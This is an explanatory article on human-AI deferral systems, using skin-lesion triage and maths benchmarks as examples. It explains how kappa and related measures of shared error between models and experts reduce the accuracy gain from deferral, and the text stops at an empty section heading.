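# Are the cases that are hard for AI models also hard for human experts?

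## Passing uncertain cases to a person, and the assumption behind it

In deferral, an AI model decides some cases itself and passes the others to a person. Hospitals use it to sort medical photographs, and online platforms use it to moderate content. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filters out the inappropriate posts that are easy to detect and human moderators screen the rest.

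Such a system can be more accurate than the model alone, because the person corrects mistakes that the model would have made. The improvement depends on how often the person is right on the cases passed to them. This is harder to find out than the person's accuracy on cases in general, so estimates of the gain often use the general accuracy instead, or assume the person is always right. Both methods overestimate the gain if people and models tend to fail on the same cases. Researchers have looked for such an overlap in image recognition, test questions and medical diagnosis.

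### Software that clears skin lesions

In England, over 650,000 people entered the health service's urgent pathway for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24, and for 120,000 of them doctors did not confirm or rule out cancer within the standard 28 days, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. To free up dermatologists, hospitals can use DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), software from Skin Analytics. Staff photograph the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, which magnifies the skin. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to keep watching the lesion. If DERM labels it pre-cancer or cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case. NHS England estimates that hospitals could discharge around 30% of cases this way.

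The lesions that DERM clears are its retained cases, and those it sends to the dermatologist are its deferred cases. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model retains, which here would be about 30%. Higher coverage saves dermatologists more time but leaves more doubtful lesions to the software alone.

DERM sorts lesions by label, so a lesion with every sign of melanoma goes to the dermatologist along with the doubtful ones. Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme is closer to standard deferral, in which the model gives each answer a confidence score, keeps cases that score above a threshold and defers the rest. The programme's software separates screening episodes with readable images and no diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage from diabetes) from those that need manual grading (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic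 eye screening programme*, 2024).

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on new technologies, recommends DERM conditionally for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. It left that recommendation unchanged when it last reviewed the guidance, in March 2026. NICE's *Committee discussion* compares software and doctors over whole sets of lesions. In one study, DERM on its own caught 94.0% of cancers and dermatologists working from images caught 97.0%. In another, DERM caught 96.0% and dermatologists who saw the patients in person caught 93.8%. When dermatologists see only the lesions that DERM has not cleared, they see a different mix, and these figures don't establish how accurate they are on it.

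Hospitals can also have a clinician check the lesions that DERM would discharge. At two NHS trusts, these second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges. DERM caught 96% to 100% of cancers at the same trusts, so most of the overturned discharges were probably benign lesions. The clinicians were often unsure about cases that the software classified as clear.

### What "hard for the model" can mean

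Model confidence is a model's score for how likely its answer is to be right. In an image classifier, it is usually the probability the network assigns to its top answer. For language models, researchers have to construct it. For example, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, each question 20 times, took the most frequent answer, and averaged the confidence the model reported with it. A confidence score is calibrated if it matches actual accuracy, so that about 70% of answers scored at 70% are right.

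"Hard for a model" can mean that the model answers a case wrongly, that it reports low confidence, or that most models fail the case.

A hospital has no reference answer to check the model against on the day of a decision, so it has to choose which cases to defer based on the model's confidence. But a model can be unsure of a right answer or confident in a wrong one. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence had a similar distribution over its right and wrong answers. Its accuracy was lower on the items where it was least confident than on the full test set (37.7% against 68.9%), but more than a third of those answers were still correct. Confident mistakes do more damage because those cases aren't deferred, so no person sees them.

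A more accurate model does not necessarily have a more useful confidence score. *System Switch* (2026) tests deferral from a fast model to a slower one that reasons before answering. On 600 questions, it compares deferring the fast model's least confident decisions with deferring the same number at random. Deferring by confidence did better only for the fast models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. It did no better than random deferral for two models, which were the most accurate of those not trained on the task. A third model, which was trained on the task, had informative confidence even though its answers were no better than those of the version without that training.

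A single model may correctly answer an item that most models fail. A gap in its training data can also make it miss a question that the others answer correctly. When nearly every model fails an item, the reference answer may be wrong, in which case high confidence among the models is justified.

Many studies measure how much the mistakes of people and models overlap, using a statistic such as kappa, which compares the overlap with what chance would produce. That overlap alone can't establish how hard the deferred cases are for people, because a deferral rule selects cases by the model's confidence. If confidence is a poor guide to error, people and models can make the same mistakes and the deferred cases may still be hardly more difficult for the person than the rest. At the extreme, a confidence score with no information in it would defer a random sample, and the person would be as accurate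 on the deferred cases as on all cases.

### Where the assumption enters the mathematics

The assumption behind many estimates of the gain is that the person's accuracy does not change with the model's difficulty. A dermatologist who is right on 90% of all lesions would, on this assumption, be right on 90% of the lesions that the software passes on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, show where it enters. They start from rejection learning, a line of work that goes back to Chow in 1957, in which a model may output PASS instead of an answer. Training looks for the model with the lowest total cost. Let mᵢ stand for the model's loss on case i (for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and let sᵢ be 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides. Rejection learning charges a fixed price c for every pass:

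total cost = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) · mᵢ + sᵢ · c]

Madras and colleagues propose learning to defer, which replaces the fixed price with the person's own loss on that case, dᵢ:

total cost = Σ [(1 − sᵢ) · mᵢ + sᵢ · dᵢ]

If the person's loss is the same number α on every case, and the second formula adds a penalty γ for each pass, then each pass contributes a loss of α + γ. Setting γ = c − α makes this equal to c, so the two formulas become the same. Rejection learning is therefore the special case of learning to defer in which the person's loss is constant. That constant is zero for an oracle who is always right, but it can be larger. For example, a doctor with the same one-in-ten chance of error on every lesion has a constant expected loss.

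If passing a case to a person always incurs the same loss, c, the best rule depends only on the model's confidence. A model that is right with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it should decide when 1 − p is no more than c and pass the case otherwise. When c is 0.1, the model should decide only if it is at least 90% confident. If the person's accuracy varies from case to case, the rule must take that into account too. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best rule then defers only if the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. A model with 60% confidence should keep a case on which the person would be right half the time.

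Madras and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment and passes any lesion that might be one to a doctor, who is even less accurate on them. Passing these lesions on makes the whole system worse, even though the model's low confidence is justified, so the model should decide them itself. If the doctor knows an illness well, however, the model should pass more often than its confidence alone would suggest. The melanoma case could easily arise, since doctors and software both use pigment as a cue.

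The best argument for the assumption is that the person often has information that the model lacks. In the melanoma example, the doctor can run further tests after a PASS, and good tests might keep the doctor's accuracy steady even on lesions that are hard to judge by eye. Testing whether they do requires real doctors, but research on learning to defer has relied heavily on simulated experts. Madras and colleagues used "semi-synthetic" data because records of real decisions were difficult to obtain. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for one image task but used synthetic experts for chest X-rays. One experiment in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) used an expert with a 75% chance of being right on five categories of image and a 20% chance on the other five. Because researchers choose where a simulated expert is weak, such experiments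 can test whether an algorithm adapts to an uneven expert, but not whether real experts are weak where models are unsure.

Estimating the person's accuracy on each case has its own problems. Verma and Nalisnick found in a simulation that Mozannar and Sontag's method put the expert's chance of being right at more than 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most of this work also treats the person's reliability as fixed over time. In a study they cite, 197 radiologists reading mammograms had a specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) of 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. A drop of that size could add to any loss from cases that are hard for both the model and the person.

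### Counting the gain with an expert who is always right

Work on language models still uses the constant-loss expert. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) aimed to bring the error rate of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, close to zero by passing doubtful questions to a human expert. They used 500 questions of the highest difficulty level from MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. They measured uncertainty by the length of the model's reasoning, because long reasoning tends to go with wrong answers. To defer a tenth of the questions, they would send the expert the tenth with the longest reasoning.

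Deferring 7.5% of the questions cut Qwen3 235B-A22B's error rate from 3% to under 1%. Deferring up to 20% cut DeepSeek R1's from about 6% to 3%. Deferral did not help OpenAI's o3, because its accuracy declined much less as its reasoning grew longer, which made length a poor signal of its mistakes.

No human expert took part. Zellinger and Thomson assume that the expert "can instantly and perfectly answer each query", and their error rate counts only the questions left to the model. The 3% error rate covers all 500 questions, while the rate under 1% covers the 460 or so that remained after the riskiest were removed.

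The benefit of deferral depends on how accurately the expert answers the deferred questions. Qwen3's exact starting error rate was 2.8%, or 14 wrong answers out of 500. Deferring 7.5% removes about 38 questions, and an error rate under 1% on the remaining 462 allows at most four mistakes. At least ten of the 14 mistakes were therefore among the 38 deferred questions, where the model was right at most 74% of the time, so the rule works well for finding the model's errors. With a perfect expert, the whole system makes at most four mistakes in 500. If the expert missed five of the 38, the total could reach nine, an error rate of 1.8%. With ten misses, it could reach 14, the same as without deferral.

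Zellinger and Thomson warn of "accuracy drag", in which the person's error rate rises on the questions the model defers because both find the same questions difficult. They think it impractical to retrain a very large model around one person, as learning to defer would require, and would rather choose an expert to suit the model by testing candidates only on difficult questions. They speculate that able mathematicians would do well on such a test, since they may find routine questions boring and do better on questions that need ingenuity. They did measure a related overlap between models. When a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, screened the questions first, the reasoning models took longer than average on those where it had low confidence. People may not follow the same pattern, but the result is a reason to test whether they do.

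### Specialists, trained readers and the public

Studies of shared difficulty involve people with different levels of expertise. DERM passes uncertain cases to a dermatologist, and Zellinger and Thomson's system would pass them to a mathematician. Xu and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid research volunteers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, individual participants were right 38.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 68.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the figures were 9.5% and 19.3%. These participants lacked the expertise for the questions as a whole, even before any sorting by the model's confidence, so their scores are little guide to how a chemist would do on the chemistry questions that a model is unsure about.

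Members of the public can do other tasks without training. For the CIFAR-10H dataset, online annotators sorted small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Even on this task, Mou and colleagues found nine annotators who had passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

Lay raters may get a hard question wrong because they lack knowledge that any specialist has, while specialists may miss a lesion because the photograph is blurred or the disease looks like something harmless. Training removes much of the first problem but little of the second, so how much a model's errors overlap with lay raters' errors is weak evidence of how much they overlap with doctors' errors.

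## How to measure whether two judges fail on the same cases

To find out whether a person and a model fail on the same cases, researchers give both the same cases, mark each answer right or wrong against a reference answer, and compare the results case by case. The method also works for two people or two models, so "judge" here means either a person or a model.

### Agreement, chance and kappa

Suppose a doctor and a model each assess the same 1,000 skin lesions. The doctor is right on 900 of them and the model on 800.

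| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 750 | 150 | 900 |
| Doctor wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The doctor is right on 90% of the 1,000 lesions but on only 75% of the 200 that the model gets wrong. Observed agreement is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong. Here both are right on 750 lesions and both are wrong on 50, so observed agreement is (750 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.80.

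Some of this agreement would occur even if the two judges had nothing in common. If their errors fell independently, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the lesions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. For two judges with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the agreement expected by chance is

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which comes to 0.74. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

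kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to compare how two people sort the same items into categories. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied it to records of right and wrong answers and called the result error consistency. It is 0 when the errors coincide as often as expected by chance, 1 when the two records are identical, and negative when the errors coincide less often than that. The paper used it to study whether people and neural networks recognise objects by the same strategy. Judges with the same strategy should fail on the same inputs, but judges with different strategies may do so too.

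In the table, the judges share 50 errors, while chance predicts 20. Because each judge's total number of errors is fixed, the 30 extra shared errors imply 30 extra shared successes. These 60 cases account for the gap between the observed agreement of 0.80 and the expected agreement of 0.74. Kappa is therefore twice the excess of shared errors, as a share of all cases, divided by 1 − expected agreement. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, write the same quantity as a covariance between whether the model gets each item right and the share of people who do. In that form, kappa measures whether the items that are hard for people are also hard for the model.

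Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors when both judges are accurate. Two judges who are each right on 95% of 1,000 cases make 50 errors each. If none of these errors coincide, the judges still agree on 900 cases, or 90%, which is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues derive the general minimum, |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, where p₁ and p₂ are the judges' accuracies. In this example, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so 90% gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of −0.05. If the judges shared 30 errors, when chance predicts two or three, agreement would rise only to 96%, but kappa would rise to 0.58.

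### What limits kappa

Two judges with different accuracies must differ on some cases. Agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, so the doctor and the model in the table can agree on at most 90% of the lesions, which limits their kappa to 0.62. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive a general ceiling for an accuracy gap d:

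kappa ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

The highest kappa two judges can reach is 0.80 if their accuracies differ by ten percentage points, 0.45 if they differ by thirty and 0.20 if they differ by fifty. They can reach these values only if one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it. With the same gap, more accurate judges have a lower maximum. For example, if a person is right on 95% of cases and a model on 65%, their kappa can be at most 0.18, and it reaches 0.18 only if the model also fails on every case the person misses. A kappa of 0.18 therefore indicates the greatest possible overlap for this pair, although it would look weak without knowing the maximum.

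Geirhos and colleagues analysed an experiment with line drawings in which nine of the ten people got between 81% and 96% of the images right, while the networks got between 14% and 38%. If a person gets 87% right and a network gets 24%, kappa can't exceed 0.09. Qian and colleagues conclude that accuracy gaps at least partly explain the low kappa between people and networks in that work.

Kappa is also 0 when one judge is perfect and the other is not. If the model is always right, the two judges agree exactly when the person is right, so observed and expected agreement both equal the person's accuracy. If both judges are perfect, kappa is undefined (0 divided by 0). *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's kappa with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. A very accurate model can therefore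 have a low kappa because it makes few errors, even if people also find those cases hard.

Kappa also becomes unstable near perfect accuracy, because 1 − expected is small and each shared error changes kappa a lot. Several of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed had 160 cases. With that many cases, one more shared error raises kappa by 0.13 if both judges are 95% accurate, but by 0.03 if both are 75% accurate. Medical data often fall in the unstable range. If DERM and a dermatologist caught 94 and 97 of the same 100 cancers, one more cancer missed by both would raise kappa by 0.23.

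### Kappa as the probability of copying

A kappa of 0.23 has no obvious meaning on its own. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give it one with a simple model. The first judge answers every case. On each case, the second judge copies the first judge's result with probability c, and otherwise answers independently with the same accuracy. The judges always agree on the copied cases and agree at the chance rate on the rest:

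observed = c + (1 − c) · expected

Subtracting the expected agreement from both sides leaves c · (1 − expected), and dividing by 1 − expected leaves c. So for two equally accurate judges, kappa equals the probability that one copies the other's result. For example, if both are right 75% of the time and the second copies the first's result on 40% of cases, they agree on 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 77.5% of cases, and kappa is 0.4. A real model doesn't copy the doctor's answers, but kappa describes their overlap as if some share of the results were identical and the rest unrelated.

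If the accuracies differ, kappa is c multiplied by a factor that depends on both accuracies. With a first judge who is right 95% of the time and a second who is right 75% of the time, the factor is 0.35, so a copying rate of 0.5 gives a kappa of only 0.17. If the first judge, whose results the second copies, is right exactly half the time, the factor is 1 whatever the second judge's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, so that kappa doesn't depend on each network's accuracy. Researchers can do this in a laboratory by blurring or distorting the images. A hospital can't adjust the difficulty of its cases, and a study that selects only the hard ones measures overlap on a different mix of cases from the one the hospital would defer.

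### How many cases a study needs

Kappa depends on a small number of shared errors, so it varies a lot from sample to sample. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw cases at random from the data, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculate kappa. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For studies still being planned, they generate artificial records from the copy model.

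In a simulation with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 cases, so a study of that size could not tell 0.45 from 0.55. The intervals were wider for judges close to 0% or 100% accuracy. With few cases, the kappa estimates for these judges were also too low on average, because some random samples contain no errors by one judge and so give a kappa of 0. Klein and colleagues advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 answers per judge and to aim for an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%.

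Many published kappa values come without confidence intervals. When Klein and colleagues added them to an earlier ranking of 52 image networks, each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The broader finding that people are more consistent with each other than with networks still held. Medical studies rarely have as many answers from each person, and specialists are often right more than 90% of the time, so a difference of 0.1 in kappa between two medical models is likely to be noise.

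### Other measures of overlap

Decision variable correlation removes the effect of the accuracy gap. It comes from signal detection theory, in which a judge forms an internal score for each case, called the decision variable, and says yes if the score passes a threshold. Two doctors may rank a set of lesions in the same order of suspicion but use different thresholds for calling a lesion cancer. Their accuracies will then differ and their kappa will be lower, but the correlation between their internal scores will still be 1.

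Qian and colleagues estimate these scores from activity inside a brain or a network. For two categories, such as cars and chairs, they find the direction in the activity that best separates them and measure how far each image lies along it. They then correlate the two judges' scores image by image and average over all pairs of categories. Because recordings are noisy, they split each judge's neurons or network units into halves and divide the correlation between judges by the correlation between halves of the same judge. When they simulated two judges with the same preference for certain categories, kappa rose with the shared preference, but the uncorrected correlation did not change.

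Decision variable correlation needs data from inside both judges. Qian and colleagues had recordings of about 100 neurons from each of two macaques, but nobody has such recordings from dermatologists reading lesions. Sebastian and Geisler's earlier version, from 2018, needs only the judges' choices, but it works only for questions with two options. Removing shared preferences can also be a drawback for deferral. If a doctor and a model both tend to call doubtful lesions benign, they will miss the same cancers, but decision variable correlation is designed to ignore that shared tendency.

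Kappa also ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. If the correct diagnosis is melanoma, and the doctor says "mole" while the model says "wart", kappa counts this as agreement, because both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a variant for language models, called CAPA, that compares the answers themselves. It also uses the probability a model gives each option. Two models that split 49% to 51% and 51% to 49% between two options give different top answers, although they are almost identical. For each multiple-choice question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that the two would pick the same option. Observed agreement is the average of this over all questions. If every question has n options, expected agreement is

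expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are now the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. Dividing by n − 1 reflects the assumption that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With four options and two models at 0.7, expected agreement is 0.52, compared with 0.58 under ordinary kappa. With two options, and each model's top answer counted as certain, CAPA and kappa are the same.

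The choice between ordinary kappa and CAPA depends on what the person does with the case. If the person replaces the model's answer, any wrong answer does the same damage, so ordinary kappa is suitable. If the person checks the model's answer, a different wrong answer at least reveals a disagreement that someone can look into, but the same wrong answer looks like confirmation. CAPA is suitable for checking because it distinguishes between these two kinds of error.

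Researchers can also compare item difficulty instead of single judges. They calculate the share of people and the share of models that get each question right, rank the questions by each, and correlate the two rankings. If people are right on 95%, 80%, 60% and 40% of attempts at four questions, and models on 99%, 97%, 90% and 85%, the rank correlation is 1 although the models are far more accurate. Athreya and Malladi cite CHART-6, a test of chart reading that compares models with people in this way. It compares the result with a split-half ceiling, how well the difficulty estimates from one half of the people match those from the other half.

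Rank correlation therefore does not fall just because the models are better, and it can use differences in failure rate between questions that most judges get right. But it requires many answers to each question, and it describes groups of judges, while a deferral system passes each case to one person. A high correlation also doesn't show that models and people often fail together. In the example above, people fail the hardest question 60% of the time and models only 15% of the time.

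### How consistent people are with one another

A person who sees the same case twice may give two different answers. Wolff and colleagues note that lapses of attention and slips of the hand cause most human errors on easy images. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fitted a statistical model to people's labelling errors and found that some items were harder for everyone, but accuracy also varied between people and within the same person.

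These slips keep kappa below 1 even when two judges find the same cases hard. If two doctors both fail the same 10% of cases, and each also slips at random on 5% of the others, their kappa is 0.66. It is therefore fair to compare a model's kappa with people to the kappa between people. If a model is about as accurate as a doctor, and its failures overlap with the doctor's as much as another doctor's would, having the doctor review its cases provides roughly the same check as a second opinion from a colleague.

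Kappa between people is a useful comparison for a model's kappa with people, but a model can exceed it. In the example, a model that fails the same 10% of cases and makes no other errors would have a kappa of 0.79 with each doctor, more than the doctors have with each other. On a benchmark of distorted images, Wolff and colleagues found an average kappa between people of 0.43. They also calculated that the record of right and wrong answers that best fits all the observers would have a kappa of 0.674 with them. That record would be right on only 67% of the images, because a more accurate one would have to be right on images that people get wrong.

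Kappa can be an imprecise yardstick. Athreya and Malladi compared ten people who had named objects from their silhouettes. Kappa averaged 0.489 over the 45 possible pairs but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Each pair shared only 80 images, so sampling noise accounts for part of that range, but a study with only two doctors could get a kappa almost anywhere in it. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) reports a similar problem with diagnoses. Kappa between the language model DeepSeek-V3 and individual experts had the same range as kappa between the experts, and kappa was too coarse to distinguish between models. That comparison used only the diagnosis each judge ranked first.

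### When the reference answer is wrong

Every measure that scores answers as right or wrong needs a reference answer, and a mistake in that answer affects all the judges. This is fairly harmless when ranking models. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time and memory use of computer programs, tested the effect of wrong reference labels. Two models are scored against the same wrong labels, so much of the effect on the gap between their scores cancels out. Treating the label errors as separate for each model overstated the uncertainty of that gap by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

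Mistakes in the reference answers used to score both judges distort measured overlap the most. Suppose that two judges are each right on 95% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and that their errors are independent, so the true kappa is 0. If the reference is wrong on 50 cases, both judges are right on about 45 of those, but the scoring counts them as shared errors, which raises the measured kappa to 0.45. Wrong references are probably more common in ambiguous cases, where a model is also more likely to be unsure, so they may make the deferred cases look harder for people than they are.

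*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much the choice of reference can matter. In it, 51 people labelled 50 medical images with and without help from an AI model. The AI's help clearly improved their accuracy when the researchers scored their answers against the images' original labels. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when the researchers scored the same answers against a new reference from independent radiologists, which covered 27 of the images.

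A reference that comes from the experts under study has the opposite effect and makes kappa too low. If a doctor's own answers serve as the reference, the doctor is right by definition, and kappa with any model is 0, as it is for any perfect judge. A panel's majority vote causes a milder version of this problem, because a mistake that most of the panel makes becomes the reference answer. Suppose the panel made the same mistake as the doctor and the model on 20 of the 50 lesions that both got wrong in the table. Those 20 would then count as correct for both, and kappa would fall from 0.23 to 0.13. This kind of reference therefore hides the mistakes that doctors and models share, which are what a study of shared difficulty is looking for.

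A model can also agree with human labels because it has learned to make the same mistakes. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) splits a model's agreement with human labels into a part that reflects the truth and a part that reflects shared errors, and shows that agreement can rise through either one. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) calculates the range of accuracy a diagnostic model can appear to have when it is scored against imperfect labels. The model looks best when its errors overlap with the label errors as much as possible, and worst when they overlap as little as possible.

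If researchers know how often the reference is wrong, they can correct a model's measured accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for a human checker who marks a right answer as right with probability s and a wrong answer as right with probability a. If the model's true accuracy is θ, then

measured accuracy = s · θ + a · (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives (measured accuracy − a) / (s − a). A checker with s = 0.95 and a = 0.2 would measure 87.5% for a model that is right on 90% of the cases, and 50% for a model that is right on 40%. The same checker therefore understates accuracy on easy cases and overstates it on hard ones, which makes the deferred cases look easier for the model than they are. The correction also requires s and a for the cases in question, and checkers are likely to be worse on difficult cases than on the rest. It repairs the accuracy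 figure but not kappa, which also depends on which cases the checker gets wrong.

Even the finding that some cases are hard for everyone can depend on the reference label. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* scored the same kind of labelling in two ways. With a consensus label as the reference, ambiguous items produced more errors. With each person's own later assessment as the reference, ambiguous items produced fewer errors, and almost all the variation was between people rather than documents. For images, a reference that doesn't depend on anyone's reading avoids this problem where one is available. For a skin lesion, that is usually a biopsy, but doctors seldom biopsy lesions that they and the software both consider benign, so the mistakes they share are the least likely to be found.

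## How shared difficulty reduces the gain from deferral

Kappa describes how much two judges' errors overlap across a whole set of cases. A hospital considering deferral needs to know how many more diagnoses it would get right, which depends on how accurate the model and the doctor each are on the deferred cases. Kappa can help to estimate those accuracies.

### The gain formula

The model gives the final answer on retained cases and the person gives it on deferred cases, so

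system accuracy = retained share × model accuracy on retained cases + deferred share × expert accuracy on deferred cases

Mozannar and Sontag use the same sum to train their models, written in errors instead of right answers. The model working alone would do equally well on the retained cases, so the gain comes entirely from the deferred ones:

gain over the model alone = deferred share × (expert accuracy − model accuracy), both on deferred cases

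An estimate that treats the person's accuracy as constant puts the expert's accuracy on all cases into this formula. The surviving share of the gain is the real gain divided by that estimate. The deferred share cancels out, which leaves

surviving share = (expert accuracy on deferred cases − model accuracy on deferred cases) / (expert accuracy on all cases − model accuracy on deferred cases)

The surviving share is 100% if the expert is as accurate on the deferred cases as on all cases, 0% if the expert only matches the model on them, and negative if the expert does worse than the model on them. It can exceed 100% if the deferred cases are easier than average for the expert. The share is not meaningful if the expert's overall accuracy is no higher than the model's accuracy on the deferred cases, because then even the optimistic estimate predicts no gain.

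Many organisations have people decide every case today, so they would compare deferral with the expert working alone. The two then differ only on the retained cases:

gain over the expert alone = retained share × (model accuracy − expert accuracy), both on retained cases

### A worked example

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. It defers to an expert on the 200 cases where it is least confident, and it would have been right on 130 of those (65%). It is right on 770 of the 800 cases it keeps. The expert is right on 85% of all cases.

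| Expert accuracy on deferred cases | System accuracy | Gain over the model alone | Surviving share | Gain over the expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 94.0% | 4.0 points | 100% | 9.0 points |
| 72% | 91.4% | 1.4 points | 35% | 6.4 points |
| 60% | 89.0% | −1.0 points | −25% | 4.0 points |

If the expert is right on 85% of the deferred cases too, they get 170 of the 200 right, and the system gets 770 + 170 = 940 right. If they are right on only 72%, they get 144 right, and the gain over the model alone falls from 40 cases to 14. At 60%, they get 120 right, ten fewer than the model would have, so deferral makes the system worse.

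The gain over the expert alone also shrinks, but it remains positive in all three rows. An expert who is right on 85% of all cases but only 72% of the deferred ones must be right on 88% of the retained ones, where the model is right on 96%. In the bottom row, the system is right on 89% of cases, compared with 85% for the expert and 90% for the model alone. A hospital that compared the system with its doctors would see an improvement, but it would get more diagnoses right by using the model for every case.

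A fall of 13 percentage points in the expert's accuracy removed almost two thirds of the gain because the expert's expected advantage over the model was only 20 points. If the model had been right on just 40% of the deferred cases, the expected advantage would have been 45 points, and the same fall would have removed only 29% of the gain. A confidence score that is better at finding the model's errors therefore preserves more of the gain, unless the cases it finds are also harder for the expert.

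### From kappa to the expert's accuracy

Suppose a confidence score were so good that the system deferred exactly the cases the model gets wrong. Kappa would then determine how accurate the expert is on the deferred cases. If both judges have accuracy a, chance alone would make them both wrong on (1 − a)² of the cases. A kappa of κ adds another κ · a(1 − a), because kappa is twice the excess of shared errors divided by 1 − expected agreement, which here is 2a(1 − a). Dividing the shared errors by the model's error rate, 1 − a, gives the expert's error rate on the model's errors, (1 − a) + κa. The expert's accuracy on them is therefore

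expert accuracy on the model's errors = a(1 − κ)

If both judges are right on 90% of all cases, a kappa of 0.07 gives 84% on the model's errors and a kappa of 0.33 gives 60%. For a model with accuracy m and an expert with accuracy e, the formula becomes

expert accuracy on the model's errors = e − κ(m + e − 2me) / (2(1 − m))

If a model is right on 90% of cases, an expert is right on 75%, and kappa is 0.2, the expert is right on 45% of the cases the model gets wrong. In 1,000 cases, the model makes 100 errors and the expert makes 250. They would share 25 errors by chance, and a kappa of 0.2 raises that to 55. The 30 extra shared errors are only 3% of all cases, but they are 30% of the model's errors.

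No real confidence score picks out exactly the model's errors. Random deferral would give the expert an ordinary sample of cases, and they would be right on 75% of them. Deferral by confidence normally falls between perfect selection and random deferral, because the deferred cases include a disproportionate share of the model's errors but also some cases the model would have got right. In the worked example, 70 of the 200 deferred cases were model errors.

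If the expert's accuracy depends only on whether the model is right or wrong on a case, their accuracy on the deferred cases is a weighted average of their accuracy on the model's errors and their accuracy on its right answers. Suppose both judges in the worked example were right on 90% of all cases, with a kappa of 0.2. The expert would be right on 72% of the model's errors and 92% of its right answers, which averages 85% over the 200 deferred cases. That is 20 points better than the model instead of the expected 25, so 80% of the gain survives. For any two equally accurate judges, the same calculation gives

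surviving share = 1 − κ

In the copy model from Klein and colleagues, the expert's result is a copy of the AI model's on a share κ of the cases, so deferring those cases gains nothing. On the rest, the expert's errors are independent of the AI model's, so the full expected gain remains. A kappa of 0.33 between equally accurate judges therefore reduces the gain by a third, however well the confidence score finds the AI model's errors.

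The loss is larger if the expert is less accurate than the model. The table uses the same model as the worked example, which is right on 90% of all cases and 65% of the 200 deferred ones, and varies the expert's accuracy and kappa.

| Expert accuracy on all cases | Expected gain over the model | Surviving share, kappa 0.1 | Surviving share, kappa 0.2 | Surviving share, kappa 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
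| 90% | 5 points | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 85% | 4 points | 85% | 69% | 54% |
| 75% | 2 points | 58% | 17% | −25% |

An expert who is less accurate than the model overall has only a small expected advantage on the deferred cases, so even a modest overlap in difficulty can remove it. As models overtake the people who check them, the gain from deferral shrinks, and the same kappa removes a larger share of it.

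These figures are probably too optimistic. They assume that a case the model answers correctly is equally easy for the expert whether the model was confident or unsure. But a model can be right on a difficult case partly by luck, and the same case may be difficult for a person. In the worked example, this assumption keeps the expert's accuracy on the deferred cases at 61% or higher, even if they got all of the model's errors wrong. A real accuracy of 60% would mean that they also struggled with deferred cases that the model got right. The estimate could be too pessimistic if the shared errors are mostly ones where the model was confident, such as a harmless-looking melanoma that both the model and the doctor miss. Those cases are never deferred, so they raise kappa without making the deferred cases harder. Finding out which error is larger requires measuring the expert's accuracy on the deferred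 cases.

### How accurate the expert has to be

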